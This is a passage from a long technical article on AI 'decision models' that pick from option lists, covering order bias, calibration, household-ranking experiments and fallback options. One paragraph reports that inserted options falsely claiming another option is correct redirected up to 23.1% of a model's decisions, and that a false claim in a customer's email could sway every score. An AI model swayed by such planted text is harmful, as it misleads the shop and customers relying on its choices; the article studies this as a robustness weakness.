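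Neither step depends on the order in which the options arrived. In the first round, the model scores each option on its own. Those scores determine the finalists, and the ranking of the finalists determines which lists the model reads. The proof assumes only that no two options tie and that the model gives the same output for the same request. With 20 options and four finalists, the model reads 20 + 4 × 4 = 36 options, compared with 400 for full rotation.

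Leaving the weak options out of the final matters because their order can change the answer. Huang and colleagues kept Qwen's three strongest options in place and shuffled only the other 17, to which the model gave almost no chance. This changed 15.3% of the answers, about as many as shuffling the three strongest among themselves.

On the two open models, Runoff brought the flip rate to zero. On three commercial services, which Huang and colleagues could use only from outside, it did nearly as well:

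| Model | Flip rate alone | Averaged over rotations | With Runoff | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 76.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 77.0% |

The remaining flips come from services that return different answers to identical requests. Runoff is weakest on questions that need reasoning, where the first round more often eliminates the right answer. On a set of hard exam questions, it scored 57.0% with Gemma, three percentage points below rotation. Runoff also violates the choice axiom, because the finalists appear together in one prompt, so a new finalist can change the odds between the others.

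### Scoring each option in isolation

To satisfy both properties, a developer has to build the model in the form given by Luce's theorem. Teng and colleagues' Prism-1 does this by restricting which other tokens each token can draw on. The prompt begins with the state and the question, and each option follows as a separate block. A block can draw on the shared beginning and on its own earlier tokens, but not on any other block. All the blocks also have the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the question. The model therefore scores each option exactly as it would if that option were the only one, although it processes all of them in a single pass.

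At the last token of each block, the software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the question whether this candidate is correct:

s(option) = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A softmax over these scores then gives the final probabilities. Suppose the model judges independently that the refund is right with probability 0.8 and the replacement with probability 0.9, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. If exactly one of the two can be right, the probabilities become 4/13 and 9/13, or about 0.31 and 0.69. The softmax gives the same probabilities.

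Prism-1 must be trained to answer this way. Without training, it got only about 30% of the validation questions right. The next table compares Prism-1 with other methods on the five test sets. The methods in the first four rows all use Gemma 4 12B and the same training data.

| Method | Accuracy | Right in both of two orders | Flip rate | Steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter read-out | 80.4% | 77.8% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
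| Letter read-out, sorted list | 81.1% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Letter read-out, averaged over rotations | 81.0% | 80.5% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.0% | 77.9% | 4.7% | 10.9% |

Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on Gemma and did not lower it on Qwen, and neither difference was statistically significant. The drop was larger on 139 questions of a kind missing from the training data, where Prism-1 scored about four points below the letter read-out on both models. Prism-1 answered more questions correctly in both orders than the plain read-out did. Averaging over rotations did about as well as Prism-1 on this measure but took many times the computation.

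Part of a steering rate can be due to chance. Teng and colleagues tried ten irrelevant options in up to three places each, and asking Jev the identical question that many times "steered" 5.1% of its decisions. With the letter read-out, adding an option at the end of the list, where it doesn't move the others, steered only 2% to 3% of decisions. A developer who can't change the model can therefore avoid much of the effect by adding new options at the end.

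The text of an added option can also redirect a decision. Teng and colleagues inserted options whose text claimed that a different, wrong option was correct. With the worst wording and placement, this redirected 23.1% of the trained Gemma read-out's decisions and 3.9% of Jev's. It redirected none of Prism-1's, because the text of one option can't affect the score of another. A false claim in the customer's email could still affect every score, since the email is part of the state, which all the blocks read.

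Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, also isolated the options from each other. Training three small models with a similar design cut their flip rates from between 7% and 18% to about 1% or less. Amit also tested the design's two changes separately on one of the models. Blocking attention between options reduced its flip rate from 8.3% to 3.8%, while giving the options the same position numbers without blocking attention raised it to 12.2%. With both changes, the rate was 0.1%.

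### When options should be compared

Scoring each option in isolation can fail because the right answer sometimes depends on the other options. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of picking the median. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but if 1 replaces 8, the median is 2. A model that scores each number alone ranks 2 and 5 in the same order both times, so it gets one of the two questions wrong however it is trained.

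Li and colleagues built pairs of this kind, about tools with different fees and about finding the one tool whose function has no duplicate. They trained versions of a small Qwen model on a mixture containing 10% such puzzles. The version that read all the options together answered both halves of a pair correctly 99% of the time, and 83% when the numbers and descriptions were of a new kind, while the version that scored each option separately never got both right. The version that read the options together also needed the puzzles in its training, and without them it got only 3% of the pairs right.

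On five benchmarks of ordinary agent decisions, neither joint nor independent scoring was better overall. Joint scoring picked the right function for a request in 93.4% of cases, against 91.1% for independent scoring. On one set of action choices, independent scoring was right 62.6% of the time and joint scoring 41.6%, partly because one game in the set almost always had the same right action, which the joint model's letter read-out never picked. Similarly, when Teng and colleagues gave Prism-1's blocks a channel for comparing options, training left it almost unused and accuracy didn't improve. In their tasks, though, each option could mostly be judged on its own, so the result is only weak evidence about questions like finding the median, which require comparing options.

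A shop can often avoid the conflict by moving the comparison into code. If it wants the cheapest fair remedy, the model can judge separately whether each remedy is fair, and the code can then pick the cheapest fair one. This doesn't work when the comparison takes judgement, as in choosing two applicants whose skills complement each other. It also doesn't work for an option such as "none of these", whose merit depends entirely on the other options.

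Near-duplicates raise a different objection, which the economist Gérard Debreu made in 1960. Suppose the model gives "replace" 0.6 and "refund" 0.4, and someone adds "send a new lamp", which means the same as "replace". The choice axiom requires the copy to take probability from both:

| Option | Before | Under the choice axiom | If the copies share |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
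| send a new lamp | not listed | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| refund | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Under the axiom, the total for sending a lamp rises from 0.60 to 0.75, although nothing about the case has changed. It seems more reasonable for the two copies to share the original 0.60. But a program that picks the option with the largest number would then issue a refund, even though the total for sending a lamp is still higher. Sharing works only if the program adds the copies' numbers together before it chooses, and a developer who knows which options are copies could just as well merge them beforehand.

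Jev's behaviour falls in between. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label kept almost all its probability, falling from 0.656 to 0.640, where the choice axiom predicts 0.49. The paraphrase took about a third of the wrong label's share instead of half. This is arguably better than following the axiom strictly. The drawback is that one option must be able to affect another's score, which also makes steering possible.

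A consistency test therefore has to specify which added options it covers. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, applies the choice axiom only to options that are neither decoys nor near-copies of another option, and requires exact copies to share the original's probability. No model can both obey the unrestricted axiom and pass the test for copies. Feng also scored an imaginary model that ignores its input and gives every option the same probability. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for consistency, higher than any of the 21 real models, but picked the right answer no more often than chance.

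## Does a model that can only choose choose well?

Software can keep a model's answer on the list and remove the influence of the list's order, but neither makes the answer right. Only tests can show how often the model chooses correctly, and the results depend heavily on the kind of decision.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested seventeen fast systems and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the same 19,663 decision states. Fourteen of the fast systems were decision models, and the other three were ordinary language models that scored the options without reasoning first. Each state gave an agent's goal, the history of its actions and observations, any applicable rules, and every permitted action. Most states came from text simulations of household chores, grid worlds and cooking, and others from customer service and coding. The right actions depended only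 on what the agent had already seen, so no model lost marks for lacking information it could not have had.

For each state, Li and colleagues also asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was holding and whether the rules permitted a certain action. The models answered each question separately, without seeing their other answers. These are the results for the six most accurate systems:

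| System | Right actions | States with every tested fact right | Share of wrong actions with every tested fact right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 73.1% |
| Clef-27B | 77.7% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 79.3% | 84.8% | 78.0% |
| Eikos-27B, the best decision model | 79.5% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 81.1% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 88.4% | 94.3% | 85.2% |

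GPT-6.1 cost about 73 times as much per state as Jev and took a median of 2.3 seconds, compared with Jev's 0.2.

Jev chose wrongly in 38% of the states where it missed a fact and in 21% of the states where it got every fact right, so better reading would probably help. The last column makes misreading look unimportant largely because Jev got every fact right in 83% of states. Those states would contain 83% of its errors even if its reading had no connection with its choices, and the higher error rate in the other states makes the actual share lower. The 21% error rate also shows how much room for error remains after a model has answered every question correctly.

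### What the factual questions can show

When a model gets the facts right and the action wrong, we can conclude that it understood the case and decided badly only if the questions covered everything the decision depends on. Suppose a shop asks a model whether a lamp is damaged and whether the customer has named a remedy. The answers may be the same for two customers, but one of them needs a lamp by Friday, so she should get a replacement and the other a refund. A model that answers both questions correctly and then refunds the customer who needs the lamp may have overlooked her deadline.

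Li and colleagues turned this into a check that doesn't involve the model. For each set of states that share the same correct answers, they look for an action that is right in every one. If there is none, the answers don't determine the right action, so a wrong choice can't be blamed purely on how the model decided. Even when the questions pass this check, answering one correctly when asked separately doesn't prove that the model used that fact when it chose.

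Li and colleagues also replayed in the simulations the choices marked wrong, and found that between 5% and 42% of each fast system's were as good as the ones on the answer key. For GPT-6.1 in the cooking games, the figure was 96% of the errors it made after reading correctly. The table therefore understates how well the models chose, especially the strongest one.

The remaining failures tend to fall on the same cases. Fourteen fast systems all chose wrongly on the same 141 states after getting every tested fact right, though no such states would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1 chose correctly on 40% of them. A developer who asks a second fast model to confirm the first one's choice will therefore catch fewer mistakes than if the two models' errors were independent.

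### Letting code combine the answers

To isolate the decision itself, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 cases in which the facts do determine the action. Each case has four rules and the instruction to apply the first one whose condition holds, with a default action if none does. A history establishes eight facts, of which only four matter to the rules. Jev answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, yet its choices varied with what else it received:

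| What Jev received | Right actions |
|---|---|
| The history | 79.1% |
| The history and a list of the irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| The history and its own answers about the relevant facts | 96.8% |
| A list of all eight facts, without the history | 100% |

In 125 of its 251 errors with the history alone, Jev skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition was also true. In another 103, it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant to the rules. The first kind of error could occur in a shop whose first rule sends dangerous items to an employee and whose third grants refunds on request. The model could correctly identify that a lamp gave a customer an electric shock and that she wants her money back, yet still pick the refund.

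The best fix was to have code make the decision instead of the model. When code applied the rules to Jev's factual answers, 99.6% of the actions were right. The three other systems that Li and colleagues report for this method reached between 96% and 100%. This supports TypeSafe's advice to combine narrow answers in code.

Code can do this only where someone can write down the rules. On a sample of the original states, where no such rules existed, adding the correct factual answers to the prompt raised most systems' accuracy by only 3 to 7 percentage points. For household chores, listing the facts a planner would need raised Jev's accuracy by 5 points, while stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object the agent had already seen, raised it by 16. Jev could identify that sub-goal itself in only 67% of states. A developer can therefore fix a failure to apply known rules fairly easily,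 but not a failure to plan.

### When one detail changes

The clearest case of models reporting a fact correctly but not using it to choose an action came from tests with customer-service policies. Li and colleagues edited one field in a customer's record so that the same policy required a different action. Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8 answered every question about the edited records correctly, but in 83 matched cases they changed their action only 22% to 57% of the time. The best system, Eikos-27B, did so 72% of the time.

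The models did better when the rules themselves changed. When given unusual rules for a cooking game, the stronger models followed them in about 90% or more of cases. They can evidently follow a new instruction, but they often fail to detect that a new date or ticket class brings a different clause of an old policy into force. A shop whose refund policy depends on such details should check them in code.

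### Calibration and cutoffs

A shop could accept these error rates if the model's probabilities showed which answers to doubt. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.

A sensible cutoff depends on whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a wrong automatic remedy costs the shop €20, and a review by an employee, who always gets it right, costs €2. If an answer has probability p of being right, the shop loses (1 − p) × €20 on average by acting on it automatically. That is less than the cost of a review when p is above 0.9. But if answers marked 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, the shop loses an average of €5 on each one. If answers marked 0.6 are right 95% of the time, the shop pays for reviews it doesn't need.

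The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. A program groups the answers into bands by probability, finds the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. For example, if one band has 600 answers with an average probability of 0.95 and 90% are right, and another has 400 answers with an average of 0.60 and 70% are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

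Li and colleagues found errors from 2.6%, for a model called Cygnet, to 26.6%, for Vega-27B, excluding two systems that rarely chose correctly. Jev's error was 6.8%. Vega's probabilities were far too low, averaging 0.51 although 78% of its answers were right. Gemma was right about as often, at 79%, but its probabilities averaged 0.98. With a cutoff of 0.9, the shop would send many of Vega's correct answers to an employee and let most of Gemma's mistakes through.

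A model's calibration in one test may not carry over to another. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found Vega's probabilities better calibrated than those of fast commercial language models on 78,362 questions about texts, documents and code. But as *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) notes, calibration is a property of a model on particular data in a particular use, so having the right type of output doesn't guarantee it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Jev to judge other models' answers. Among verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9, 2.1% were wrong on one test set and 6.5% on another, although the second figure is based on only nine errors. The shop would therefore have to set its cutoff using its own past cases.

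*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) tested Jev on problems with known probabilities and rephrased them without changing the answer. Rephrasing changed Jev's probabilities more for choice questions than for yes/no questions and scores. A correction brought its probabilities for two-option choices much closer to the true ones and, in a worked example, changed which action followed from a cutoff.

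Good calibration is also not enough for a cutoff to work. A model that is right 76% of the time and always gives 0.76 is perfectly calibrated, but no cutoff can separate its mistakes from its correct answers. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well Jev's probabilities separate the two, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Jev scored 0.83 when it had to work out which projects a person was in at the end of a log of people joining and leaving. When the researchers added a summary that left out the latest change, Jev usually repeated the outdated answer, and the score fell to 0.53. A cutoff therefore gives the shop little protection when an earlier program has put a wrong summary into the state.

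### Ranking households for housing help

Decisions about who gets scarce help have no correct answers to check against, which makes a model's choices harder to judge. Homelessness services in St. Louis calculate a vulnerability score from each household's answers to a questionnaire. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two language models use these answers to rank 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, with each group ranked separately.

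The models compared two households at a time and picked one for transitional housing, which offers longer stays and more support than an emergency shelter. Comparing every pair would have taken too many model calls, so the software sampled about 40% of the pairs. It then combined the results with Rank Centrality, an algorithm that follows a random walk through the network of comparisons and tends to move from losing households to winning ones. The households it visits most often rank highest.

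Running the whole procedure twice with the same model gave very different rankings. Agreement between the two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For the young people, one model's two rankings had almost nothing in common. The rankings also correlated only weakly with the official vulnerability scores, from −0.20 to 0.22.

The disagreement with the official scores doesn't prove the models wrong, since researchers have criticised the questionnaire for bias and for oversimplifying people's needs. The disagreement between runs is a more serious problem, because a family's chance of a home would depend on which run the office used, and no theory of who deserves help could justify that.

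Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, because Pokharel and colleagues had to keep the confidential records on their own computers. They also tested eight other models, most of them larger, on ten published pairs of households. Each of these mostly gave the same answer when given the same pair again, although different models favoured different kinds of household. The instability may therefore be partly a weakness of small models.

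### Circular preferences

Even within a single run, pairwise comparisons can form the kind of cycle mentioned earlier, in which a model prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A. The six possible rankings compare as follows:

| Ranking | Judgements it contradicts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A |
| B, C, A | A over B |
| C, A, B | B over C |
| A, C, B | C over A, B over C |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A |
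| C, B, A | B over C, A over B |

Every ranking contradicts at least one judgement, because whichever household comes first has lost to another. Three rankings contradict only one judgement, but each puts a different household at the top. If only one flat is available, the model's judgements can't determine who gets it.

If a model picks household A over B, B over C, and C over A, its choices don't settle who gets the flat. The result may then depend on an accident of the software, such as the order in which it compares the households. Suppose the program compares two households and then compares the winner with the third. The household left out of the first comparison always wins. For example, if A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C.

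Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used a measure from 1940 to count such cycles. If every household meets every other, and household i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of circular triples is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of groups of three households. A group without a cycle has exactly one household that beats the other two, and a household with sᵢ wins does this in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 groups. Subtracting the groups without cycles leaves the number of cycles, T. In the example, each household has one win, so T = 1 − 0 = 1. The *coefficient of consistency* is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest number of cycles possible for n households. It ranges from 0, when there are as many cycles as possible, to 1, when there are none.

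Pokharel and colleagues applied this to the St. Louis households and to 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which for lists this long means that roughly 2% to 5% of triples were circular, compared with 25% if coin flips decided each pair. Agreement between runs was also far better than in the earlier study, at 0.85 to 0.93 on a stricter scale. Even so, an agreement of 0.88 on the 698 families means that about 6% of pairs, or some 14,600, changed order between runs.

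The improvement probably came largely from the prompt, because both studies used the same households and one of the same models. The new prompt defined vulnerability, which the earlier one had left undefined, and asked for a short justification. Pokharel and colleagues found that asking for an explanation made the choices more consistent. However, the prompt asked for the decision before the reasons, and the two sometimes conflicted, so another model had to read the whole reply and extract the verdict. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning before choosing helps.

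A model can rank cases consistently between runs and still produce many cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Qwen's rankings were the most stable but usually had the most cycles, while Llama had the fewest cycles in every group. Pokharel and colleagues advise comparing every pair in a sample of 30 cases, which takes 435 calls, before ranking anyone. More comparisons won't fix the cycles if the sample contains many, but the office needs more if there are few cycles and the ranking still changes between runs.

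Scoring each household separately would prevent cycles, since numbers always have an order, but it would not test whether the scores are good. Neither measure can detect a model that is consistently unfair, because a program that ranked households alphabetically would get a perfect result on both.

### Choosing at once or reasoning first

Models that choose quickly do well on short, self-contained questions. Chen and colleagues found that Jev correctly answered 72.6% of their questions about a given text or case, slightly more than GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, reached 81.1% at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model. *SO-Arena* (2026), which treats Luna as a reasoning model, places it about ten points ahead of the best decision models, though Luna was tens of times slower and did not lead in every subject.

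The gap widens as decisions need more steps. Yang and colleagues sorted 738 real decision questions by how much a reasoning model had to write to answer them. Jev got 99% right when the reasoning model needed fewer than 250 tokens, and 50% when the reasoning model needed more than 4,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jev, because Yang and colleagues removed the questions that the reasoning model usually got wrong. But Jev's results follow a similar pattern on *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding the best explanation for some evidence. Jev scored 88.0 on short everyday cases, near the top, but 36.0 on long detective stories, where the comparison score for language models was 73.3.

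Even a little reasoning can help. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had to work out from the deadline and the length of each task that too little time remained for more work, and then choose a final action. It chose the best action in 668 of 1,200 cases with reasoning and in 74 without it. Reasoning at low effort cost less than twice as much per decision as not reasoning.

Delay can cancel these gains when the situation keeps changing. The reasoning model in *System Switch* (2026) played a live game using images that were 9 to 29 seconds old by the time it acted. A shop that answers parcel complaints by email doesn't have this problem.

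Reasoning also introduces errors. GPT-6.1 was right in 70.9% of the customer-service cases, the lowest of the six systems in the table, mainly because it kept replying to customers when it should have carried out what they had just confirmed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested reasoning models from four families for human-like biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, and found that longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce them. A written explanation may also not reflect how the model reached its choice, which makes the explanation less useful to a reviewer than it appears.

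A developer can use both by letting the model reason only when its confidence is low. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested this with a probability cutoff of 0.70, and accuracy on 768 questions rose from 71.0% to 84.4%. Allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning on every question gave 85.5%, but the selective method took 46% less processing time. The method depends on the model having low confidence when it is wrong, so it would not have caught Jev repeating an outdated summary.

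Price matters much less in a housing office than in an agent that decides at every step. Comparing 40% of the pairs among 698 families takes about 97,000 calls. At the prices Li and colleagues paid per decision state, that would cost about $13 with Jev and $960 with GPT-6.1. Either sum is small compared with the harm of giving a flat to the wrong family. But nobody has shown that a strong reasoning model would rank these families well. The only reasoning model in *Can LLMs Rank?*, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, produced more cycles than Llama in all four groups.

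## What happens when no listed option is right?

In most of the tests described so far, every list has a right answer, but in real cases the list may not contain one. Suppose a customer writes that the courier reversed into her garden wall while delivering a lamp, which arrived in perfect condition. She attaches photos and gives the van's registration number. The shop's list has only "replace", "refund" and "ask for more information", because its author forgot to include "escalate".

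Even when none of the three options is right, a decision model must divide a total probability of one among them. The invented figures below show why the result can look normal. The model separately estimates how likely each response is to be fair, and the software divides each estimate by the sum of the estimates for that case.

| Response | Fair for a cracked lamp? | Fair for a broken wall? | Share of the total, in both cases |
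|---|---|---|---|
| replace | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| refund | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| ask for more information | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Each response is fifteen times less likely to be fair in the second case, but the shares are the same in both, so the shop sends a new lamp to a customer with a broken wall.

### Lists with no right answer

In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) measured how confident decision models are when a list contains no correct option. He tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions on three tasks: choosing a tool for a request, choosing the passages that support an answer, and choosing which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. For tools and passages, he removed every correct option. Some lists then held only the wrong options that came with the question, and others held options drawn at random from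 elsewhere in the data. For the legal task, he used 153 cases in which the state had violated none of the ten listed articles.

He first ran the lists without a way to decline, then reran most kinds of list with "none of the above" added. The ranges cover the three models.

| Wrong options on the list | Average probability of the top option, with no way to decline | Share choosing "none of the above" when listed |
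|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.74–0.79 | 93–98% |
| Random passages | 0.49–0.71 | 100% |
| The question's own wrong passages | 0.61–0.67 | 79–88% |
| Legal articles | 0.83–0.87 | 7–37% |

The models were most confident on the legal cases, with an average probability of 0.87, and were also worst at declining there. That average means at least about a third of the answers had a probability above 0.8, so an organization using 0.8 as its cutoff would have acted on all of them.

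The difference is probably due to how closely the wrong options resemble a right one. A random passage is usually about another subject, so the model can reject it on topic alone. The question's own wrong passages are harder to reject. For a question about whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, they describe tournaments that Rubin played in. In the legal cases, somebody had complained about the state, so the facts probably resembled those of a violation. To answer "none of the above", a model had to judge that every possible complaint failed.

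Munot didn't isolate the effect of how closely the wrong options resemble the right answer, but Zhong, Li and Lai did in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), using stock calculations. Jev chose "None" in 20% of cases when the wrong totals were off by 1 to 5, and in 88% when they were off by 195 to 200. A test with obviously unsuitable options will therefore make a fallback option look more reliable than it is.

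### Adding a fallback option

OpenAI advises developers to include a fallback option such as "other" for cases that fit none of the categories, according to the Italian technology site TuttoTech. TypeSafe gives similar advice for Jev. This is good advice because a decision model otherwise has no listed way to decline. But the model must also choose the fallback when no other option fits, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

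Zhong and colleagues gave Jev 100 short sums, each with three possible results and "None". Jev picked the right result 99 times when it was listed, but chose "None" only 7 times when it was missing. For example, Jev chose 639 from 642, 639, 644 and "None" for 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641. Renaming the fallback "Other" or "None of the above" made almost no difference. When the prompt stated the result of the sum, however, Jev rejected every list that lacked it.

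Jev also made no errors on 64 refund-policy cases, whether or not the right answer was listed. The shop could therefore reasonably use "none of these" when the model has to apply a simple policy. The shop should be much more careful if the options are refund amounts that depend on a price, a voucher and a delivery charge, and should have code calculate the amount first.

The failures also occurred outside arithmetic, in medicine. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer to clinical questions with "none of the above". On questions that Jev had originally answered correctly, it now chose "none of the above" about 70% of the time and a wrong diagnosis or treatment the rest of the time.

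A fallback can also be the right answer for an ordinary case. For example, a shop may have separate departments for billing and delivery, and send everything else to general support. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with four small open decision models. Each question belonged to a known category, which had its own option in one version of the list. In the other version, a different category replaced it, so the right answer was "Other".

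One model, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 questions in a separate test. On these questions, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when their category had its own option, but 23.1% of the time when they belonged under "Other". It had evidently learned to recognise the categories but not to choose "Other" when a question's category wasn't listed.

The wording of that rule also mattered. Xie and colleagues defined "Other" either by listing the categories it covered or by saying that it covered everything without its own option. The two definitions mean the same thing, but Intern-Decision's success rate at choosing "Other" on the full set of questions fell from 59.4% with the first to 22.6% with the second. On another set of questions, a different model did better with the second definition. A developer therefore can't rely on one wording for every model and task.

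Moving the rule into code helped. When Intern-Decision picked from the full list of categories and code then looked up the matching department, it handled both versions correctly for 65.8% of questions, compared with 21.0% when it chose directly using the second definition. But code can't correct a wrong category, and this method still sent 22.8% of questions to "Other" when they had an option of their own.

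### Letting the model abstain

A shop may also want the model to decline when a right option is listed but the model is likely to miss it. Du and colleagues tested this by keeping all the medical answers and adding "abstain". Jev abstained on about 4.5% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than its accuracy on all the questions before "abstain" was added. On the questions it still answered, it did slightly worse than before, because adding the option had changed some of its answers.

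In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev abstained on 28 of 3,414 rating decisions. Most of those decisions may have had a suitable rating, so the low rate doesn't prove that Jev abstained too rarely. To judge an abstention rate, a developer needs to know how many cases the model should have declined. Roitman notes that some models use fallback options too rarely and others too often, so the test set needs both cases with a suitable option and cases without one.

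Models find rules about when to defer even harder to follow when the rules involve a trade-off. Xie and colleagues gave models the estimated quality of a fast answer, the estimated quality of a slow one and the extra cost of waiting. The rule was to defer only if the gain exceeded the cost. They varied the weight given to the cost so that the correct action changed. None of the four models chose correctly under both weightings on any question. When the prompt included the finished calculation, two of them did so on every question. If the shop sends a case to an employee only when a mistake would cost more than her time, its code should compare the two costs.

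### Cutoffs and separate questions

Developers can also have the system decline to choose when the top probability falls below a cutoff, but Munot's averages show that this misses many lists with no right option. A low top probability may also mean that two options are both good. If a refund and a replacement would both be fair, each might get 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.8 would send an easy case to an employee.

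A better signal may be the probability of the fallback option. In Zhong and colleagues' sums, "None" tended to get a higher probability when the right result was missing, even though it rarely came first. Using 20 other problems, they chose a rule that rejects the list whenever "None" gets at least 3%. On the 100 test problems, correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while correct choices from complete lists fell only from 99% to 97%. The results were less favourable for purchase totals, where rejections rose from 24% to 79% but correct choices fell from 94% to 86%.

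Such a cutoff may fail on another task. Lu and Wu (2026), in *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models*, tuned cutoffs for Jev to catch as many incomplete lists as possible while rejecting at most 5% of complete ones. The cutoff tuned on descriptions of companies, animals and other subjects was 0.06. When applied to messages expressing emotions, it rejected 69.3% of the lists that contained the right label. The cutoff tuned on the emotional messages was 1.00, so it never rejected anything. The shop would also have to include past cases with no right remedy when tuning its cutoff.

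Another approach is to ask a separate yes/no question about each option and decline if every answer is no. On the sums where no candidate was right, Jev rejected all three 99% of the time. Zhong and colleagues got this result with the service's yes/no question type. When they asked the same questions as choices between "true" and "false", the rate was 27%.

Asking about each option separately works when each can be right on its own. In the tennis example, neither passage answers the question alone because a reader needs both players' birth dates. Jev gave the passages yes-probabilities of only 0.31 and 0.14, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected both. If two remedies are fair only together, such as a partial refund and a new lampshade, the shop should list them as one option.

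Du and colleagues ranked the medical answers using separate yes-or-no questions, then rescaled the yes-probabilities to add up to one. With a cutoff of 0.9, the two versions of Jev were right on 90% to 97% of the answers that met it, compared with about 80% for ordinary choice questions. But only about half as many answers met the cutoff, and the method made another model, D3-27B, worse at separating good answers from bad. Rescaling also brings back the problem in the first table, so a shop that uses this method should check the winner's original yes-probability before acting.

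### Can a restricted model still refuse?

A chatbot can refuse a request by answering "I can't help with that". Constrained decoding and letter read-outs discard that reply, as they do any other text that isn't on the list, so in that sense a forced format removes the model's ability to refuse.

However, a service can report a refusal separately from the listed options. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a separate field that records a refusal and, where possible, the policy area that triggered it. OpenAI's *Class ResponseOutputRefusal*, a reference page for Java programmers, defines a refusal as its own type of output, with an explanation. In both cases, the developer doesn't need to list "refuse" as an option, but their program must check for refusals.

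Decision models differ in how they respond when no option is right. In Munot's tests, Jev and d1 answered every question. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused 11.7% of its lists and yes/no questions, including 46% of the lists made of random options. Its refusals included neither probabilities nor a reason. Munot took one refused question about a set of passages and changed one thing at a time. The model answered when he added a fitting passage, when he added "none of the above", or when he changed the question to suit one of the passages. This suggests the refusal meant that nothing on the list fitted, though he tested only one case this way.

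A program can't assume that every refusal means no listed option is right. A customer's description of an electric shock might trigger a safety filter even though "escalate" is on the list and plainly right. The shop should treat any refusal as no decision and send the case to an employee. Retrying until the service returns an option would defeat the purpose of allowing refusals.

### Who writes the list?

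A fallback limits the damage from a bad list, but it can't supply the missing remedy. What a list leaves out depends on where it comes from. A person who writes the list, as in the shop, can review every option but won't foresee every case. The list may also come from a database, as when a housing office ranks the households on its register. A family that never managed to register won't be ranked, however urgent its need.

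Ordinary code can also build the list. In the Twenty Questions example on Stately's *Decisions* page, the code offers the model only the moves that the rules currently allow, though an allowed move may still be a poor choice.

For longer lists, a search step often picks a few candidates. The model's success then has a ceiling:

P(success) ≤ P(a good option is on the list) × P(the model chooses it, given that it is on the list)

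The formula gives an upper bound because the chosen action can still fail when software carries it out. If a search finds a good remedy for 90% of parcels and the model picks it in 80% of those cases, at most 72% of customers get one. Even a model that always picked the good remedy could not raise this above 90%.

A longer list raises the first factor but may lower the second. Lu and Wu used a word-matching search to shortlist the most likely of 150 intentions behind a customer's request, and included a "none" option. The last two columns below combine how often the search found the right intention with how often each model rejected a list that contained it. This calculation assumes that the model chose correctly whenever it didn't reject such a list, so the real success rates would be lower.

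| Intentions offered | Right one on the list | Ceiling for Jev | Ceiling for Laya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.7% | 87% | 76% |
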